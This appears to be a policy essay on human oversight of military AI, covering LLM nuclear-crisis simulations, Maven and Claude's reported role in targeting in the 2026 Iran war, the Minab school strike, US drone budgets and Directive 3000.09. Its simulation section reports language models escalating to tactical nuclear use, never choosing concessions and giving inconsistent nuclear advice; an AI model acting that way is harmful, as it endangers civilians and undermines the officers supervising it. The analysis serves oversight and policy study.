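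People seem to defer to a machine even after working with it for a long time. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. Each cadet then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

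The robot and the human adviser were equally persuasive, so what looks like automation bias may partly be ordinary deference to a colleague. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their decisions only because they had a second chance to think.

### Language models in simulated crises

A large language model, a program that generates text, can give reasons for its advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, but these models may still shape the options those people see.

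Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Every game included nuclear alerts or posturing by at least one side, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 86 per cent for Claude. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of random accidents built into the game.

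*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint than Payne did. It put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The format probably explains much of the difference, since Jensen's models answered one question at a time, while Payne's played a long contest against an opponent who was also escalating. Neither study shows how readily AI in general would start a nuclear war.

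Inconsistency is the more troubling result for a supervisor. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some disagreement was inevitable because they used a setting that makes models vary their answers and shuffled the options. But an officer who asks once sees one fluent answer, with no sign that the next run might differ. Asking five times would take little effort and would show how much the answers vary. It would not make the advice safe, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

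Models also escalated in earlier tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises simulations in which every model escalated at the start and none calmed the crisis over 14 simulated days. All these results apply to particular model versions, which developers replace within months. None of the simulations had a human decide whether to accept the model's advice, so they cannot show how often an officer would follow it.

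### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza and to search large databases of suspected combatants. Press reports in 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers, described reviews of about 20 seconds for a name Lavender had flagged. The army says its analysts, not its software, identify the targets.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the accounts of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. Only the army has the records that could show how long reviews took.

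If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came before any review. Suppose software scores each person on how closely he resembles a known fighter, and a commander sets the minimum score for putting a name on a list. If the commander lowers the minimum, the list grows, and the added names are those with the weakest evidence. Analysts who faithfully apply that standard will then approve more wrong names, even if they spend an hour on each. In that case, whoever set the minimum controls the system and bears much of the responsibility.

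### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Its main software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and lines of attack.

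The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also used Claude for intelligence assessments and to simulate battles. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

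A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Several teams can work at once, so the average time available to review each target is 86 seconds multiplied by the number of teams.

| Review teams on duty at any moment | Minutes per target if every candidate passes | Minutes per candidate if half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 29 | 14 |
| 50 | 72 | 36 |
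| 100 | 144 | 72 |

The table assumes that one team reviews each target once, all the reviews happen on the same day, work arrives evenly and nobody takes a break. Real campaigns don't meet these conditions. Planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, which would have allowed far more time for each. But a review from months earlier may be out of date.

Much of Maven's appeal is that it needs few people. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If those 20 people worked in pairs, with half of them on duty at a time, the five teams on duty would have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets over 24 hours. Two thousand people on the same schedule would have 12 hours for each target. These are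 not Central Command's staffing figures, but they show how cutting staff can reduce the time available to check each target.

A military can make time to review targets in a planned campaign by adding reviewers. Checking 1,000 targets in one day, at 20 minutes each, would take 14 teams working around the clock, which the United States could easily afford. More teams would not help a ship's crew with a missile 80 seconds away, because every team would have the same 80 seconds. The argument that war is too fast for people is therefore much weaker for a bombing campaign, whose pace the attacker largely chooses, than for missile defence.

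A faster pace also produces more mistakes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that automation increases the number of strikes a force can carry out. If the error rate stays the same, ten times as many strikes will hit ten times as many wrong targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

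No inquiry has published a finding that AI played a part in the strike. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, although officials had described it as almost complete for months. Both houses of Congress were then considering provisions to force its release. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a conclusion that does not depend on what software did.

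The reported failure began years before the strike. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had long shown walls and separate entrances, and later a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

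According to officials cited by Hindustan Times, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. They also said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

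Semafor reported in March that people, not AI, were to blame, and the later account largely agrees. People left an error in the record, and others trusted software to catch it. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

By the officials' account, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well, which is an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only errors of commission, so the reassuring West Point results do not cover the kind of failure that reportedly mattered at Minab.

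Maven's accuracy at recognising objects is a separate problem. Maven was about 60 per cent accurate in Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved since then. But at Minab the mistake was already in the database, so more review time would have helped only if the reviewers had looked beyond the database, at recent images or the analyst's note.

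### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Training is the most common proposal. The West Point results are consistent with training working, but neither that study nor the nine-country survey tested it by giving a course to randomly chosen soldiers and comparing them with others. In the survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on the machine most. If their knowledge caused this, a short introduction to AI could be worse than none.

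Some indirect evidence supports interfaces that show uncertainty. Cadets and people in the full nine-country sample gave less weight to an adviser whose testing was incomplete, although the 702 civilians in the West Point comparison did not. But all of them saw a general label for the adviser rather than a confidence figure for each target. Such a figure would also reflect only the uncertainty that the software can measure. A program that treats database entries as correct could show high confidence that a school is a barracks if the entry is wrong.

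Independent confirmation addresses that problem more directly, provided the second check uses different information. A second officer who reads the same database will repeat the first one's mistake. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Such measures reduced over-reliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing targets. Holbrook's own participants committed to an answer before receiving the robot's advice and couldn't go back to the evidence. Most still changed their answer when the robot's differed, so deciding first is apparently not enough under those conditions.

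After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These could well catch an outdated record if they compare it with new images. But they could also repeat the original problem by giving busy staff another reason to assume that a colleague or the software has already checked the target. The military could test whether the tools help by planting errors in an exercise, such as a clinic listed as a depot, and comparing how many staff catch with and without them.

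None of the experiments above tested limits on a weapon's area and duration, or the power to abort. Limits do not depend on anyone's attention, so a drone set to shut down after 40 minutes will do so even if its operator has fallen asleep. They are much less useful when a fixed target has been mislabeled, because the weapon then goes exactly where its users sent it. The power to abort helps only if someone learns of the mistake before impact. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, which was too late to stop the missiles.

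Commanders can also slow down. Halving the number of targets per day gives every review team twice as long for each one. It also gives the enemy more time to move its launchers and commanders. That delay may be unacceptable for mobile targets, but it matters less for buildings.

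## What are governments paying for?

Most remedies for weak supervision, such as realistic exercises, independent testers and extra reviewers, cost money. Budgets show how much governments spend on them, and how much they want the weapons themselves. The best-known figure of 2026, nearly $55 billion for a single American drone organisation, is a request that Congress has not granted.

### One programme, several budgets

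An American defence programme can have four different budget figures for the same year. The Pentagon requests a sum. Congress authorises an amount in its annual defence policy act, which provides no money, and supplies the money in a separate appropriations act. The Pentagon then spends it, often over several years. Headlines tend to report the request, which comes first.

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests drones and the software that lets them work together. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to acquire thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, particularly for the Pacific. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described DAWG as a "pathfinder" that works alongside companies and gives them live feedback, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

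Congress gave the group $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion. Both figures are from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research budget of the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War. Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget. The other 98 per cent depends on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

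The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) compares the budget request with the bills Congress had produced by September. MeriTalk reported the Senate appropriators' version in November.

| Stage | Amount for the group | Multiple of 2026 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriated for 2026 | $225.9 million | 1 | Law |
| Requested for 2027, regular budget | $1.0 billion | 4.4 | Request |
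| Requested for 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | 237 | Request |
| Whole request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 242 | Request |
| Authorised by the House bill and the Senate committee's bill | $1.0 billion each | 4.4 | Not law |
| Appropriated by the House committee's bill | $1.0 billion | 4.4 | Not law |
| Appropriated by the Senate committee's bill | An "additional" $3 billion | 13, or 18 if added to the $1 billion | Not law |

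If the Senate's $3 billion is added to the regular request, the group would receive $4 billion, a huge increase for a small organisation but only 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

Actual spending is harder to find because the research budget reports it only for 2025, when the group did not yet have its own line.

The 242-fold increase also exaggerates how fast total American drone spending would grow. ExecutiveGov reports that the request contains more than $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology across the department, triple the 2026 level. That implies about $25 billion in 2026, of which DAWG's budget was less than 1 per cent. If the $74 billion includes DAWG's whole request, the Pentagon is also asking to concentrate about three-quarters of the money in that group.

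### What the drone money would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion, which it calls Drone Dominance, into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land, and on and under the sea;
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones, including protection for more than 250 sites;
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of modular containers;
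- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and controls that let machines operate together;
- $4.3 billion for "force generation", which covers personnel, exercises, system integration and upkeep.

Of the $55 billion requested, $16.9 billion, less than a third, would buy drones, and about 8 per cent would go to the software that makes them cooperate. More than a quarter would go to stopping other people's drones, where the case for autonomy is strongest. The request is therefore not all for autonomous weapons. The overview does not state how much autonomy the $16.9 billion worth of drones would have, and further details are classified. A remotely piloted drone and one that picks its own targets would appear under the same heading.

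The whole sum is also in the research budget, although much of it is for purchases. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the Pentagon can buy items with research money but typically doesn't buy a large lot of one thing that way. He presented this as an advantage, because the technology changes too quickly for the military to settle on one design and buy it for years. It also means that the American figure for autonomy research includes containers and leased land, which affects any comparison with another country's research spending.

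Totals for AI are also inconsistent. The overview includes a request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, mostly computing capacity that could serve many purposes besides weapons. The Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks combined. These figures probably overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. They also leave out AI inside other programmes, because the budget lists a missile with improved image-recognition software under missiles.

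### Why most of the money may never arrive

Hurst gave three reasons for putting so much of the request into reconciliation. The Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, some of the increases were meant to be one-time, and the technology was changing fast. These are reasonable arguments for buying prototypes, but less convincing for operators, maintenance and bases, which cost money every year.

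MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that Republican-led House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Republican Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, had complained in January that one-time infusions of cash could not replace consistent annual funding. NDTV Profit's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback* reports that the Pentagon had provided "scant justification" for DAWG's increase, and quotes the budget expert Todd Harrison, who saw no complete plan for the money.

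Congress had already used reconciliation once to fund the Pentagon, providing about $150 billion in 2025. By February 2026 some Democrats complained that the money was largely unaccounted for. Senator Chris Coons wanted the Pentagon to explain how it was spending that sum before asking for more, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the law came without the usual explanatory statement linking each provision to a line in the budget. That is partly why an outsider can see that Congress funded a broad purpose but may not be able to trace the money to a particular weapon.

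On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority, no longer waiting for a second reconciliation bill, released a spending bill that moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's $350 billion reconciliation request into regular spending. The bill is more informative than the original request because the committee had to choose among the Pentagon's wishes, and it put interceptors and missiles well ahead of autonomous drones. It provided $47.2 billion for munitions and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, a little over half of what the administration wanted for the shield. DAWG received an extra $3 billion, less than 6 per cent of its reconciliation request, and a separate task force received $2 billion to counter drones.

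Even that bill is only a proposal. The committee's chair had not announced whether or when members would debate it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). In July the House had opened the way for a much smaller reconciliation bill, with $60 billion for urgent needs from the Iran war. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that the Senate had not begun its part of the process by mid-November. By early December, reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

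Meanwhile, the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Such laws normally continue funding at the previous year's rate, which would give DAWG about $19 million a month, compared with more than $4.5 billion under the full request.

*US defence chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for the full $1.5 trillion on 5 December, calling it "a bare minimum" for the department. His chances get worse in January, when Democrats take over both houses. IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Democrats were considering a total closer to $1 trillion. DAWG could still do well within a smaller budget, since members of both parties regard drones as important. But it would have to compete with ships, aircraft and pay for funding,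 and the reconciliation request was designed to avoid that competition.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also announced plans for a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), under a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The Army, Navy and other services normally buy equipment and train people, while combatant commands such as Central Command direct operations. AUTOWARCOM would combine some of both roles. Hegseth said it would become the department's main buyer of autonomous technology and that DAWG would help to launch it.

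A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo from the team's leaders sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The team is to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by 31 December and send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January. The approved mission is to integrate the forces and industry so that they can build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly, while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. As quoted, the mission includes nothing about testing or human control.

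The command needs legislation. Senators on the Armed Services Committee had taken up the idea before Hegseth announced his plan, and in June they approved a version of the annual defence policy bill that would let the Pentagon create a combatant command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Roger Wicker, the committee's chair, argued that a single command would standardise how the services use unmanned systems. Support in the House looks weaker. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts about the effort. Lawmakers might also fail to pass the annual bill for the first time in 65 years, according to a Washington Post warning cited in Report's *Donald Trump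 urges Congress not to cut $1.5 trillion budget* (2026).

Several experts think a combatant command is the wrong kind of organisation. Mark Cancian of CSIS would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them over to the services. He thinks letting a distant headquarters take over drone operations would be a very bad idea, because drones have to work closely with the troops around them. John Ferrari, a retired general, said nobody on a Pentagon panel about the command knew how to build anything like it, but they had at least set a direction. Both spoke to Defense One and appear in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*.

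Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, an article critical of the Senate's version, adds that the Pentagon had been considering cutting the number of combatant commands from 11 to eight. In it, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicted that the new command would act as a "sales team" for robots. This is a serious concern for safeguards, because an organisation whose purpose is rapid adoption has little reason to publicise a failed test, so somebody outside it must be able to. But a central buyer could also help, because it could require the same tests and records from every manufacturer, which scattered programmes find hard to do.

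According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes nothing. Some version of the command may therefore exist by October 2027, but with less authority and perhaps very little money.

### Figures from other governments

The figures other governments publish cover things too different to rank. Most of the figures below come from official announcements in 2025 or earlier, and governments may have revised them since.

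| Government | Official figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than £1 billion | Announced in 2025, for delivery by 2027 | A "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, weapons and AI software |
| European Union | About €8 billion | 2021 to 2027 | All joint research and development under the European Defence Fund, with 4 to 8 per cent for disruptive technologies of any kind |
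| China | 1.78 trillion yuan | 2025 | The whole announced defence budget |
| India | ₹1 billion a year | Set before 2025 | The armed forces' AI projects |
| Japan | About ¥100 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Unmanned aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles for coastal defence |
| South Korea | About 61 trillion won | 2025 | The whole defence budget, from pay to weapons |

These figures cover different things, so they can't be directly compared as measures of military AI spending. India's, about $12 million, leaves out drones that the services buy through ordinary contracts, while Japan's, more than $600 million, includes hulls, engines and batteries. Britain's is for a network that helps people choose targets and passes the information to weapons, so most of it should be counted as decision support. The European fund supplements member states' own spending.

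China's figure is the least useful because Beijing announces only one total each year, about $250 billion in 2025, and does not publish how much of it goes to AI, drones or autonomy. This leaves room for very large claims, such as Trump's on 2 December 2026 that China's military spending was more than $4 trillion including subsidies, about 16 times the official 2025 figure. The official total may well leave out some military spending, but that doesn't make Trump's figure reliable. American officials who justify spending on autonomy by pointing to China have to rely on other evidence, such as the weapons China displays.

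### Money for safeguards

No budget in the table shows a total for safeguards, but the American one shows several of the parts. The most important is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Developers tend to test a system in the conditions they designed it for, while the independent testers are meant to find out how it performs in rain, under jamming, or with a tired crew. Those conditions can greatly affect software that recognises targets, as Maven's results in bad weather showed.

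The Pentagon's request for 2027 would cut this office's budget by two-thirds. Some other testing budgets would rise.

| Line in the research budget | 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $226 million | $54,600 million | 242 times as much |
| Test and evaluation technology | $1,674 million | $3,834 million | 2.3 times as much |
| Central investment in testing | $808 million | $1,154 million | Up 43 per cent |
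| Testing during development | $37 million | $35 million | Down 5 per cent |
| Independent operational test office | $336 million | $112 million | Down 67 per cent |

The second and third lines together would double, to about $5 billion, so the Pentagon does not appear to be abandoning testing. But these lines serve weapons of every kind, and the budget does not show how much of the money would help test autonomy. They also pay for something different from the first line, because a better test range lets engineers learn more about a drone but does not give Congress an independent opinion on whether the drone is ready.

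The independent office's funding for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and vehicles perform under real attack, would fall from $108 million to $11 million. Its separate line for test activities and analysis, $76 million in 2026, would disappear. The department may have moved some of the work, because a new $9 million live-fire line appears elsewhere in the budget, but that is less than a tenth of the live-fire cut.

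The office had already lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law did not require. He argued that redundant functions slowed the delivery of good weapons to soldiers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior defence officials replied that weapons might reach soldiers faster, but that critical independent oversight could be lost.

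*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, shows that the test office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found several reasons for the shorter list, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Even with the shorter list, there are almost four programmes for each authorised post, up from about three.

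GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes other than major acquisitions. These include classified programmes and "middle tier" ones, which follow a faster process than ordinary weapons programmes. This matters for autonomy because a $1,000 drone whose software changes every few weeks doesn't look like a major acquisition, even if the military buys 100,000 of them. If the Pentagon buys autonomous weapons mainly through fast or classified programmes, the law may not guarantee independent testing.

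In 2026 the test office's budget was about one and a half times DAWG's. The 2027 request would give DAWG 486 times the test office's budget. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because the services and individual programmes also pay for tests and Congress is unlikely to grant the full request. If DAWG received only the $1 billion in the regular budget, it would have about nine times the test office's budget. Even then, compared with 2026, DAWG's budget would more than quadruple and the test office's would fall to a third.

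Training is easier to overlook because it has no budget line of its own. The $4.3 billion for force generation would help train operators, planners and commanders to use autonomous systems, and this could include teaching them when to distrust the software. It would also pay for upkeep and system integration. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy includes some testing. If both sums were counted entirely as safeguards, which is far too generous, safeguards would make up 16 per cent of the $53.6 billion.

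Spending on legal reviewers and assurance research is even harder to find. Lawyers who review weapons would not normally appear in a research budget, because they are paid from other accounts. Research into whether AI systems behave reliably can be included under broad headings such as "Warfighting Performance" without being listed separately. The cost of a few dozen more lawyers would be too small to notice beside any of these figures. A government could show its commitment to responsible use, at almost no cost, by publishing how many reviewers and testers it has and how many systems each must examine.

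Congress can also attach conditions to the money. The Senate committee's policy bill would limit funds for DAWG and for Hegseth's travel until the Pentagon delivers reports required by earlier laws. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its autonomy directive, 3000.09, was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the Iran war.

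## How does the United States govern autonomy in its own forces?

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on autonomy in weapons. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Michael agreed that it needs updating. In 2026 the president ordered a rewrite, and a Senate committee voted to turn much of the existing policy into law. The AI company Anthropic also went to court after the Pentagon blacklisted it in a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

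### What the directive covers

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version as the first major update.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it. For groups of targets, the directive draws the same line as the Geneva chair: an operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not just a model of tank.

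Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Their classification depends partly on how troops use them. They count as semi-autonomous if the troops' tactics make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unarmed aircraft or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion has become the most important because it seems to exempt Maven and other decision support systems, which helped to choose far more targets in Iran than any autonomous weapon is known to have chosen.

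### Two reviews

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports the officials.

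At the first review, the officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area its users intended or, if it cannot, to stop or prompt the operator for more input. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review, and developers must have a plan for realistic tests.

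At the second review, the officials need evidence that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and the legal review must be complete.

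A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". If a drone's software changes every few weeks, someone has to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and a tight schedule gives them a reason to decide that it isn't.

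### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against objects;
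- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

A few simple cases show where the line falls.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| Gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
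| Drone that can only home in on a tank its pilot has picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an optional mode for finding tanks | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Program that recommends targets to analysts | No | Apparently not a weapon |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover the uses for which the case for autonomy is strongest. Relying on what the makers "intended" is riskier, because a drone that can choose its own targets can avoid review if nobody means to use it that way. The Geneva chair's understanding depends instead on what a system can do. The directive partly reduces this risk by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, but that protection depends on commanders knowing what their software can do.

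In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive those reviews. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit for a waiver. But a waiver covers only the senior reviews, and separate paragraphs of the directive still require tests and a legal review for every weapon.

### What "appropriate levels" demands

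The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". In practice, the phrase's meaning comes from the review criteria: clear controls, trained operators, limits on time and area, and users who follow the law of war. The directive does not require anyone to monitor weapons outside the exempt categories.

The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Three officials could approve a weapon that targets people without human supervision if they were satisfied with the tests and the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems.

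The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive puts no number on "acceptable". This is reasonable, because an error rate that is tolerable for a gun firing at missiles over the open sea could be disastrous for a drone searching a town. Reviewers could still set a number for each weapon and publish it after the review, at least for weapons that are not secret, but the directive doesn't require them to.

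Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's wider AI guidelines. In October 2026 GAO reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six guidelines, which date from 2021. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

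Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. GAO's staffing figures are harder to dismiss. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which helps teach staff about the guidelines, had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed a copy of the revised version in June, and NDTV carried its report.

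A new chapter on the future predicts a move from "human in the loop" systems towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. An attack weapon that worked this way would still need both senior reviews, and the directive has allowed officials to approve such weapons since 2012. The doctrine could matter more for software that isn't a weapon, because it covers the whole targeting process, including the decision support that the directive seems to leave out. "Initiates actions" could mean that a program moves a satellite, nominates a building as a target, or fires a weapon. These actions need very different amounts of supervision, and the passages Bloomberg quoted do not distinguish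 between them.

The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible, and the doctrine requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. It also predicts that AI will raise the tempo of operations, which would leave less time for oversight unless the military adds reviewers.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require either, and the Pentagon determines which decisions are "critical".

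### The order for a new directive

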